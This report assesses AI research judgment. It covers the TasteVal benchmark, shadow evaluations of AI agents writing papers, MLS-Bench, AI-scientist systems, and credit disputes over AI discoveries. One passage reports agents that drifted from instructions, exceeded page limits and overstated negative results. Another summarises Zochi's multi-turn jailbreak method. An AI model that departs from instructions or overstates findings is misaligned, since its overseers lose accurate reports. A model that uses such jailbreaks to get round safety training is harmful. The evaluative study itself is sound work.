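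It also helps to score the parts of a proposal separately, because a single overall score would hide differences between them. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work but mostly fail to pick better questions.

Whether it is worth judging ideas before testing them also depends on how much money and time a test takes. In Kanke's study, an agent working alone proposed, coded and reran five experiments for about $15, or $3 each. It makes little sense to argue about which experiment to run at that price. When a single test takes someone a hundred hours, even a score that predicts results only weakly may be worth using to discard the bottom half of a long list.

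Agreement with experts becomes a worse test as models improve. Suppose experts pick the better of two proposals 70 percent of the time, and a model picks it 90 percent of the time, with mistakes unrelated to theirs. The model and the experts will agree on 66 percent of pairs: those where both are right (0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63) and those where both are wrong (0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03). A model that copied the experts, including their mistakes, would agree with them every time but be right only 70 percent of the time. On a benchmark like TASTE, the copy would score much higher than the more accurate model, which would fall short of the human estimate of 77 percent.

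Today's models probably don't judge ideas better than researchers do. Reversing the order of two proposals moved the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and order wouldn't affect a good judge. But TASTE could not identify a model that did judge better, because its main test requires a model to predict what one particular researcher thought and set aside its own view. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own judgment instead, Opus 5's score rose from 51 to 62 percent, while Sonnet 5's fell from 52 to 46. On 16 of the pairs, most of the other researchers disagreed with the official answer, so a model marked wrong on those pairs may have been right.

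If a capable model and the experts disagree about which of two proposals is better, running both would show who was right, as long as an experiment can settle the question. Running only the disputed proposals would take far fewer projects than running them all. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* scores a model on what its own experiments achieve, so it doesn't need the experts' opinion.

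## How well do AI systems choose and interpret experiments?

Models chose badly between two written proposals when Baig and colleagues tested them, but they might still do well when they direct their own experiments, because they can then learn from each result and change course. Jaffe and Sherburn designed *TasteVal* to test this. They give every participant the same problem, so the benchmark measures how well a model designs experiments and draws conclusions from them, but not how well it chooses a problem.

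### How TasteVal works

*TasteVal* has eight tasks modelled on work at AI companies, such as choosing training data, training language models and making a model resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that future models can't be trained on them, but they published a similar one that they didn't use. That task provides a small language model, a fixed training script and about 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of unfiltered web text in nine languages. The goal is to pick the 500 million tokens that will make the model best at all nine languages. This is hard because the collection has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu.

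The model under test plays the Researcher. It reads the task and describes an experiment in ordinary language. A natural first experiment here would give each language an equal share of the 500 million tokens, repeating the Zulu text until it fills its share. A second AI, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on a single high-end chip and reports the results without offering advice. The Researcher then decides what to try next. The two repeat this until the experiments have used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed.

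The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it has to reject any description that leaves out an important decision. The Researcher can't run code or see the Coder's code, and two AI monitors check the messages in each direction. After an experiment that produces a solution, the Researcher sees a score on one set of data, but its final score comes from another set that it never sees.

Twenty-four human experts also played the Researcher, with the same Coder and budgets. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours beforehand reading about their task's field, and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt became the baseline. Twenty models made six attempts per task.

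### The compute multiplier

The compute multiplier is the number of times less experimental compute a researcher needs than a baseline to reach the same score. Here the baseline is the best human attempt:

compute multiplier = expert's compute to reach a score ÷ model's compute to reach the same score

Two runs rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker run's final score. If an expert uses all 40 hours and the model passes the expert's final score after 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2, however much higher the model scores afterwards. OpenAI's o1 was weaker than the experts and has a multiplier of 0.07, which means the experts needed about 7 percent of the budget, or just under three hours, to match what o1 achieved in 40 hours.

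Jaffe and Sherburn combine runs with a geometric mean, so a run twice as efficient as the expert and one half as efficient average out to 1. They compare each very weak or very strong model with another model closer to its level, then convert the result into human units.

They also report a performance multiplier, which ignores speed. It scores each final result on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best human result gets 1. These are the results for some of the models, with 95 percent intervals:

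| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Best human attempt | 1 | 1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 (0.71–1.15) |

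Opus 5.5 is the only model here that clearly beats the experts. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can vary enormously from one to another. The comparison somewhat favours the experts, since it sets a model's typical attempt against the best of two or more human attempts. The experts also had more money behind them, with an average run costing $9,123, including the expert's salary, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5.

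The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95 percent interval 1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant change in pace.

These figures are compatible if scores rise quickly at first and then level off. An expert might spend the last 20 hours of a run on a small gain, so a model that is only slightly better can pass the expert's final score many hours earlier. Opus 5.5 needs less than half of the expert's compute, but its final results are only 14 percent further from the weak solution than the expert's. The compute figure matters to a lab that is short of chips. The figure for final results is more relevant to how quickly AI-directed research is producing better results, and its growth has not accelerated.

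### How the models and the experts work differently

The best models reach good scores sooner than the experts, even though they interpret individual results less carefully. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest runs first measured how much the score varied between identical training runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was luck.

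The experts also worked in smaller steps. They proposed 49 experiments per run and cancelled about five, while Fable 5.1 proposed 24 and cancelled fewer than one. The experts typically changed one thing per experiment. Fable included several training runs in each experiment, so it rarely abandoned an idea partway through.

Some of the models' efficiency may come from knowing roughly how an experiment will turn out, since a researcher who can predict a result doesn't have to run the experiment. To test whether models can do this, Jaffe and Sherburn gave them the description of an experiment, along with the results of earlier ones from the same run, and asked them to predict its score. Always repeating the last score gave an error of 0.608 on their measure, while randomness in training makes an error of at least 0.211 unavoidable. Over 1,173 experiments, the best models closed about half of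 the gap between these two figures. Kanke's agents also showed some ability to predict results.

Thinking for longer between experiments may also help. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while the Coder worked, instead of waiting as usual. It then often wrote down numerical predictions and stated in advance what would make it stop an experiment. It became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the true effect could be zero.

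Splitting the work between a Researcher and a Coder might make models perform worse, because the Researcher never sees the code or the raw logs. When Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs as a single agent, its compute multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 for separate roles. These results suggest that the split does little harm, but the interval for the ratio between the two multipliers runs from 0.69 to 1.67, so the split could still lower the multiplier by almost a third.

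The single agent did about three times as many training runs and cost about half as much, so separating the roles changed how the model worked. Separating them probably matters least on tasks like these, where a table of numbers contains most of what the Researcher needs. In the table-to-text project, by contrast, the ungrammatical sentences mattered a lot, and a Coder's report might well have left them out.

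### Research taste or metric optimisation?

Much of the evidence that AI can do AI research comes from tasks with a fixed, narrow metric. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) objects that research also involves choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question and recognising when to start over. An agent can't learn these skills just by raising a score. The paper predates *TasteVal*, but the objection still applies, since every *TasteVal* task has a score to improve.

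Jaffe and Sherburn concede part of this. They had an AI model sort 540 of the models' final submissions into *TasteVal*'s four classes (tuned, composed, modified and invented), and none had the new component required to count as invented. A search of about 1,600 more experiments from the best runs, including failed experiments, also found no such component. They conclude that progress on the benchmark has come mainly from "shallow and moderate optimization", such as adjusting settings and adapting known techniques.

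The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20 percent were tuned, 72 percent were composed and 8 percent, from about two of the 24 experts, were modified. The models' more efficient runs looked similar, with composed submissions in the majority. So the models' lack of inventions doesn't show that people are more creative. A human or AI researcher with one chip, 40 hours and a visible score has little reason to risk trying a new kind of component. *TasteVal* doesn't test what a model would do with a problem that required one.

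Access to the score helps the models a lot. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote "messy" versions of four tasks, in which the model isn't told how submissions are scored and gets no validation data. On these versions, the compute multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had access to the score, so 0.54 probably understates how Opus 5.0 would compare with people who didn't.

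In the messy versions, the models had to devise their own measure of progress. Opus 5.0 often found public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly held out part of its own training data, and scores on that data often predicted the test score poorly. Deciding what to measure is part of research, but *TasteVal* normally provides the researcher with a measure.

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also tests directly whether agents can devise new methods. In each of its 140 tasks, an agent has to improve one part of a machine-learning system, such as the rule that updates a model during training. The benchmark fixes the training setup that all methods share and limits the model's size, so an agent can't win by training for longer or using a bigger model. The new method also has to work in at least three different settings. The agent gets the complete code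 of at least three strong methods designed by humans, and it can't search the web.

On a scale that combines all the tasks, the best human methods scored 42.6. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, scored 28.1 with its first tested version and 36.0 after up to three tests. But it beat the human methods in two of the twelve areas, robotics (45.6 against 41.7) and optimisation (50.1 against 41.3).

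To test whether models find tuning easier than inventing, Lyu and colleagues rewrote the instructions to ask for engineering improvements instead of a new method. This raised the scores of the weaker models but made little difference to the two strongest, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even so, the experts who read the submissions mostly found recombinations of methods that the agents had been shown. The agents rarely added new components, and when they did, they usually gave no reason why the components should work.

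Another of their experiments gave agents more choice over which experiments to run. On five tasks about training language models, an agent could normally do three full-size training runs. Here, it could divide the compute of the first two among many smaller runs before committing to a final method. This freedom should help a good experimenter, but only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of that compute. Opus 4.6 used much of it and did worse.

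That fits *TasteVal*, where these two models have compute multipliers of 0.21 and 0.40. The best models now score several times higher, so the *MLS-Bench* results probably understate what current models can do.

Developers may also be able to train the skill of proposing experiments separately from coding. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that can query a second model, the Ideator, for ideas when it needs help with a data-science competition. Training a small Ideator by reinforcement learning raised the pair's scores on 51 competitions not used in training. These tasks again have a clear metric, so an idea counts as better here if it raises the score.

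### Two research questions without a metric

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test agents on questions with no score to improve. In a shadow evaluation, an agent gets the central question of an unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote the paper grade its answer. The agent can't look up the findings because they aren't online. The graders have spent months on the same question, so they can judge an answer in more depth than reviewers in an ordinary blind review can.

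They chose two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The first is about whether researchers can break a language model's persona into separate traits, then measure and control them by changing the model's weights. The second is about models that make predictions from tables of data. When new data differ from the examples these models were given, their accuracy can drop without anyone noticing. The task was to build a detector that raises an alarm when accuracy drops but ignores harmless changes in the data.

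The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI use and a separate budget for renting chips. It could search the web, delegate work to other agents and request AI reviews of its drafts. Its goal was to write a paper good enough for a top conference.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty set-ups on rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The researchers patched a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft, but they didn't help with the experiments.

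The original authors rejected both papers, scoring the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1, but they found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The persona paper's highest mark was 3 out of 4, for originality. In this report's terms, the agents were better at conception than at selection and interpretation.

Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures from the agents' logs:

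- The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires. They rejected promising hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, then presented the negative results as findings.
- They responded to criticism without much creativity. When AI reviewers found serious flaws in the design of a study, the agents usually added caveats or made a smaller claim.
- They didn't go back and start again. The detector agent had ruled out all six of its approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, although it had more than four days left.
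- They managed their resources poorly. Both spent less than half of their AI budget, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline.
- They gradually stopped following instructions. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

The detector paper has the clearest error of interpretation. When its approaches failed, the agent argued that nothing inside the model could improve on existing detectors. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this "a huge leap", because a few failed attempts don't show that every attempt must fail. (The agents were at least honest. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper look better.)

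More criticism would probably not have fixed the papers. The agents' AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the points the human graders later made. But it listed serious problems alongside trivial ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. We also can't tell from two bad papers whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

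To check whether the agent software was to blame, the researchers repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. This agent also ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. It managed its budget badly in the opposite way, by spending all $3,000 in just over two days. However, it found and used a dataset with real changes over time or place, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

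The study has several weaknesses. It covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the answers. They may also have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which could have influenced how they read the logs. The bug in the agent software also wiped the agent's working memory 14 times in one project and five times in the other.

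The study has no human comparison either. The original researchers took months, and nobody gave another researcher six days and the same budget. The grades show that the agents fell well short of a top conference's standard, but a person working under those conditions might have too.

### Why the two kinds of test disagree

*TasteVal* suggests that the best AI, Opus 5.5, experiments more efficiently than the experts, while the agents in the shadow evaluations handled their experiments badly. This apparent contradiction arises partly because the two studies mostly tested different models. The shadow evaluations used Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose compute multipliers on *TasteVal* are 0.84 and 0.59, so neither beats the experts there.

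The age of the models can't be the whole explanation, though. A multiplier of 0.84 is close to expert level, and the graders clearly rejected Opus 4.8's papers. The problems were also different. *TasteVal* specifies exactly what counts as a better answer, while the persona agent had to decide which traits were worth studying and what evidence would show that it could control them. Its graders complained mostly about choices like these.

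*TasteVal* and the shadow evaluations also give different kinds of feedback. On *TasteVal*, a bad idea usually gets a bad score soon after the model tests it, so a model that sticks with the idea can see that it isn't working. The agents in the shadow evaluations got long written reviews and had to work out which criticisms should make them change direction. When Jaffe and Sherburn removed the score from otherwise similar tasks, efficiency fell by about half, which suggests that clear feedback accounts for a good part of the difference in results.

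*TasteVal* also rules out one of the five failures by design. The Researcher has to keep going until the budget runs out, so an agent that would have stopped early, as both Opus 4.8 agents did, has to run more experiments. That is fair for measuring how well a model designs experiments, but it means the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can judge when its work is good enough.

The obvious next step is to give newer models open-ended questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to use more papers and test GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but they don't appear to have published results as of early December 2026.

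Less direct evidence comes from METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June. The model solved some difficult software tasks that no public model had solved before in METR's tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. The shadow evaluations found much the same weakness in less capable AI.

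In November, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These tests are not shadow evaluations, and a model can fail a task for reasons unrelated to research judgment, but the results make it less likely that the problems disappeared with the next generation of models.

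### Choosing the next step in real research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, tests judgment on a smaller scale, in single decisions about what to do next. Anthropic took records from January to March 2026 of its researchers using Claude on open-ended problems, such as working out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour that the session later had to recover from. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

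Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, so these results don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next step was strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time.

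Researchers face both kinds of moment in their work, in unknown proportions. If the two were equally common, a model with win rates of 64 percent on the first set and 20 percent on the second would have the better suggestion 42 percent of the time. It would still be useful as a second opinion, particularly if the researcher could tell which suggestions to take.

The judge's comparisons were also uneven, because it knew the outcome of the researcher's choice but nobody had carried out the model's suggestion. In the first set, the researcher's step had visibly gone wrong, which favours the model. In the second, the researcher's step was known to have succeeded, which favours the researcher. A judge from the same family as the models might also prefer their reasoning, although the low win rate in the second set suggests that it doesn't always favour them.

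The rise from 51 to 64 percent is better evidence than either figure alone, because both models were tested on the same moments under the same conditions. It suggests that models are getting better at a kind of decision researchers make many times a day. But someone else had already chosen the problem in every session, and Anthropic says large gaps remain in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue.

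## How much of the thinking in AI-scientist systems came from people?

In the best-known cases of AI-scientist systems, people still chose the problem, or at least the area it came from, though the companies that build these systems often call the results autonomous. The systems differed widely in how much of the remaining work they did. Some turned a topic into a finished paper, while others stopped at a list of hypotheses for people to sort and test.

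### Six systems, stage by stage

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, introduced its first system in August 2024. *The AI Scientist* (Lu et al., 2024) describes how the researchers gave it working code for three small machine-learning projects, one of which trains a language model. The system proposed changes to the code, searched a database of papers to check that each idea was new, ran the experiments and wrote them up for about $15 a paper. It could only pursue ideas that fitted one of the three projects, so the researchers had already ruled out most of machine learning when they chose the starting code.

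The second version, which Yamada and colleagues (2025) describe in *The AI Scientist-v2*, works without starter code. People gave it a broad topic to suit a workshop at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. The system did everything from the hypothesis to the finished manuscript, and Sakana's researchers then read the results and picked three papers to submit.

Intology, a startup, used its system Zochi to produce *Tempest* (2025), a paper about getting language models past their safety training over several turns of conversation. People chose the general subject of jailbreaks, and Zochi came up with a method that tries many lines of conversation at once and follows up the ones where the model has started to comply. According to Kirgis and colleagues, people also helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and reply to the conference's reviewers.

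Google's AI co-scientist, from February 2025, covers less of the process. A scientist writes a research goal, and agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them by comparing them in pairs. Specialists decide which hypotheses to test and do the lab work.

In 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit in San Francisco, gave its system Robin the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature, suggested helping certain cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and ranked drugs that might do this. People tested drugs in the lab, and Robin analysed the data and proposed a follow-up experiment. A second round of suggestions led to ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug.

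AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves computer programs. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores any new version. Language models propose edits, and the system builds on the versions that score well. One of its results was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best earlier method needed 49.

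| System and date of result | Problem | Idea | Selection | Execution | Interpretation | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, August 2024 | People (starting code) | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| The AI Scientist-v2, April 2025 | People (broad topic) | AI | AI for experiments, people for papers | AI | AI | AI |
| Zochi, May 2025 | People (general area) | AI | Mostly AI | AI | Mostly AI | Both |
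| AI co-scientist, February 2025 | People | AI | AI ranks, people choose | People | People | People |
| Robin, May 2025 | People (disease) | AI | Mostly AI | People in the lab, AI for data analysis | Mostly AI | People |
| AlphaEvolve, May 2025 | People | AI | Automatic, by people's scoring program | AI | People | People |

Every system has the same entry in the ideas column, which makes the systems look more alike than they are. Robin proposed a biological mechanism to target without being told which mechanisms to consider. AlphaEvolve proposed edits to a program whose purpose and measure of success were already fixed. Both supplied ideas that their results depended on, but Robin's idea was at a higher level.

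People's contribution is easiest to overlook in selection. A scoring program ranked AlphaEvolve's thousands of programs, but people wrote that scoring program and so decided in advance what would count as better. For mathematical problems like matrix multiplication, that may be a small contribution, because everyone agrees that fewer multiplications are better. In drug research, however, choosing what to measure can be most of the difficulty.

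The table also leaves out the people who built the systems. A developer who instructs an agent to check for earlier work, or to repeat a surprising experiment, has put some research judgment into the software. That judgment helps with every project, so it would be odd to credit it to a person each time. But if a developer rewrote a prompt for one project until the answer came out right, that is a contribution to that project. Readers can't tell these two kinds of work apart from a table like this one.

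### Why an accepted paper says little about the split

Sakana and Intology both cited peer review as evidence of their systems' abilities. One of the three papers Sakana submitted to a workshop scored above the acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it, as agreed beforehand with the organisers. A paper by Intology's system, Zochi, was accepted to the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing that is considerably harder to get into than a workshop.

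Reviewers at these conferences often disagree. According to Kirgis and colleagues, NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees in both 2014 and 2021. The committees reached opposite decisions on about a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. NeurIPS also doesn't expect reviewers to verify every line, so a paper can be accepted with mistakes that nobody checked for.

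One acceptance means even less if nobody knows how many of the system's other papers were rejected. Generating a paper costs little, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. Suppose that each paper independently has a 10 percent chance of acceptance. A developer who submits ten has a 65 percent chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.9¹⁰), which is enough to truthfully announce that the system has written a peer-reviewed paper.

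Sakana disclosed that it submitted three papers and that two fell short. But its researchers had picked those three as the best of a larger number, so the system's overall success rate was presumably lower than one in three. Picking them also took skill. A system that writes one good paper in 20 is of little use to someone who can't recognise the good one.

Better reviewing would fix the noise, and a full list of submissions would fix the reporting, but reviewers would still see only the finished manuscript, which doesn't show who did the thinking. In Zochi's case humans also helped to answer the reviewers' objections, which can decide whether a borderline paper gets in. (Shadow evaluations at least fix in advance what the people supply.)

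### The CRISPR-like repeats

The most contested case so far is from biology. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria, with "only high-level direction" from the company's scientists. A biologist in Copenhagen replied that his team had found it first and had been discussing it with Claude.

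Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA. Its gene sits next to a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. The layout resembles CRISPR, which researchers first noticed as odd repeats in bacterial DNA and later turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

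Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the team wrote one brief, asking Claude to search 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins for reverse transcriptase systems that nobody had described. Agents running the model Claude Mythos 5 then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they worked. They recovered about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to review.

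ART came from a side investigation. While reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, an agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. Anthropic's scientists then showed in the lab that the virus's repeats are copied into a set of distinct short RNAs. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does.

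People chose the problem, the database and the lab tests, and they decided which of the 19 reports to follow up. The agents did the searching and most of the selection, and one of them noticed the repeats that made ART interesting. The brief, as Constantin summarises it, doesn't mention repeats, so noticing them counts as the AI's own idea, though a fairly small one. The most important hypothesis would explain what the repeats are for, and nobody has proposed one yet.

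People also chose a promising family of enzymes for the agents to search. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Anthropic's paper on the search, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues note that reverse transcriptases in bacteria often come with a partner protein and RNA encoded in the same stretch of DNA. Biologists who know this will look at the DNA near the enzyme's gene. Claude may well have known it too, since it is in the published literature, but the choice of this family made an interesting find more likely.

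Some outside biologists think the announcement oversold the AI's part. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) quotes Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, who said such systems are good at "grunt work" when experts direct them. Finkelstein pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more impressed, because an agent had taken a broad direction and used its own judgment about what mattered in the data. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes a widely shared post in which a biologist argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does.

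Even if that post is right about how much the find is worth, it doesn't show that people were the ones who noticed it. Finkelstein's objection bears more directly on who did the thinking. Experts can direct an AI through the brief, the software that runs the agents, or training. Anthropic says a single team works on everything from training Claude in biology to running the lab experiments, so its biologists could have shaped the search well before anyone wrote the brief.

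### The Copenhagen team's claim and Anthropic's reply

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, the Copenhagen biologist, said that his team had been studying ART and related molecules for four years and had used Anthropic's models regularly for the last three. *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's summary of a New York Times article, reports that the team has not published its findings. Mestre asked whether Claude had reached its result by its own reasoning or had been guided partly by the team's work.

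Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART. It also said that Claude had not been trained on users' input and that the company's molecular biology team has no access to records of what users type.

According to Recul's summary, Mestre told CNN in October that the private Claude account held drafts of a doctoral dissertation and analyses of these systems. Mestre called the two results "essentially the same finding", but did not allege that Anthropic had deliberately taken the work and acknowledged having no way to prove that it had. Mestre thought it more plausible that earlier scientific knowledge and human direction had played a much larger part than "autonomous discovery" suggests.

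Mestre's Copenhagen team may have found ART first, Claude may have learned about it from the team's files, and Anthropic's scientists may have steered the search more than they said. These are separate claims, and each could be true without the others. The first is the least informative about AI, because if Claude found ART independently after Mestre's team did, Anthropic loses priority but the agents still did what Anthropic says they did.

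The resemblance between the two findings is weak evidence of a leak. Both groups were studying natural sequences, and anyone who reads the DNA beside the right enzyme can see the repeats. Two teams searching similar data for odd reverse transcriptases could easily find the same one. The resemblance would be stronger evidence if both had proposed the same elaborate theory about what the repeats do.

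Yoon and colleagues also have session transcripts that show an agent examining the DNA and recognising the repeats. They traced this behaviour to particular signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. Independent rediscovery, not a leak, therefore seems the most likely explanation. But Anthropic holds the transcripts, the model and the training records, and Mestre's drafts are unpublished, so outsiders can't compare the two findings or check the denial about training.

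### The bacterial gene-transfer hypothesis

Google's co-scientist had prompted a similar suspicion a year and a half earlier. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria by building virus-like shells. The shells need a tail to get the DNA into a new cell, and a tail usually fits only certain species. The team wanted to know how the same pieces had ended up in very different species, and after years of work they had found that the shells can pick up tails from many viruses, including ones that infect other species.

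They had not published this when they asked the co-scientist the question. Within two days, the system returned five ranked hypotheses, and the top one was that the shells interact with a wide range of viral tails. Penadés was surprised enough to ask Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

The journalist Michael Le Page pointed out a less mysterious source for the idea in a March 2025 New Scientist article. The material the team gave the system included the team's own 2023 paper, which reported that these pieces of DNA steal viral tails to spread. At the time, the researchers thought the tails had to come from viruses infecting the same cell. The new finding was that tails from elsewhere work too. Penadés agreed that all the parts of the answer had already been published and credited the system with putting them together.

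Le Page's reading makes the achievement smaller, but the system still had to get from "steals tails" to "steals tails from other species' viruses". The question was how the DNA crosses between species, which took the crossing for granted and strongly suggested an extension of this sort. A researcher who believed the 2023 paper's limitation would have rejected the answer, and the system may have reached it by ignoring the limitation. That could be a useful lack of prejudice or just careless reading, and one success isn't enough to tell which.

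Possible sources of the answer are easier to rule out in the Imperial case than in ART, because the Imperial team knew the answer, wrote the prompt and could list everything it had supplied. But the case is weaker evidence of originality, because people had chosen the puzzle and the prompt contained a large part of the solution. The brief for the ART search contained much less of the answer, but the suspected leak there is in training data that no outsider can see.

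### Tracing an idea to its source

An obvious way to trace an idea is to search for it in earlier work. A match shows that the idea was already available, and so isn't new even if the AI's developers thought it was, but the AI may not have got it from there. Finding no match is even weaker evidence, because earlier work may use different words or, like Mestre's, be unpublished.

Whoever searches for earlier work also needs to know the field. When Joeran Beel and colleagues tested The AI Scientist in 2025, its own literature check classed established techniques as new, including micro-batching, a standard way of splitting up training data. The agent that proposed an idea is a poor judge of whether the idea is new. A specialist should at least look for the same mechanism under other names.

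It helps to search for the parts of an idea as well as the whole. In the gene-transfer case, before the team published, a search for the complete hypothesis would have found nothing, but a search for "steals tails" would have found most of it. The AI can have contributed only the remaining step. Someone can then judge how hard that step was, ideally without knowing that an AI took it.

Prompts and logs give more direct evidence about a particular project. The prompt shows what people told the system, and the log shows what the system had read when the idea first appeared. If a hypothesis appears right after a researcher's comment or a retrieved paper, that comment or paper is a likely source. Logs can also rule out human help during a run if they are complete and someone other than the developer can check them. They can't show what people discussed before the run or why people picked one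 report out of 19, though a decision record would cover some of that.

No log shows what a model absorbed in training. An agent trained on text about ART might still write that it had spotted the repeats by eye, because its written reasoning need not reflect everything that influenced it. The internal signals that Yoon and colleagues found show that the model does respond to repeated DNA, so Claude could have detected the pattern without being told, but something else may still have led it to look there or choose to report it.

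Reading a log is a better way to judge how much of the thinking came from people than counting its words. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* describes a system whose agents play a principal investigator, several specialists and a critic. People gave high-level oversight and did the lab work, and they produced about 1 percent of the content. With that share, they could have contributed almost none of the thinking or nearly all of the thinking that mattered. The brief that started the ART search set the whole problem, though it was a tiny fraction of the 215.6 million tokens that the agents went through.

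Rerunning the system without a suspected hint tests whether the hint made a difference. For the gene-transfer hypothesis, someone could run the co-scientist 20 times with the 2023 paper and 20 times with another paper on the same topic. If the right answer ranked first in 15 runs with the 2023 paper and in two without it, the paper would account for most of the system's success. Several runs are necessary because the system can give a different list each time.

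If the model still produced the answer without the paper, it might have learned the paper's contents in training. A model trained only on older data would avoid this problem, but it would probably be less capable, so its failure could be due to either the missing hint or its weaker ability. The problem is especially difficult in Mestre's case because the team has used Claude for three years, and any Claude model old enough to rule out prior exposure would be far weaker than Mythos 5.

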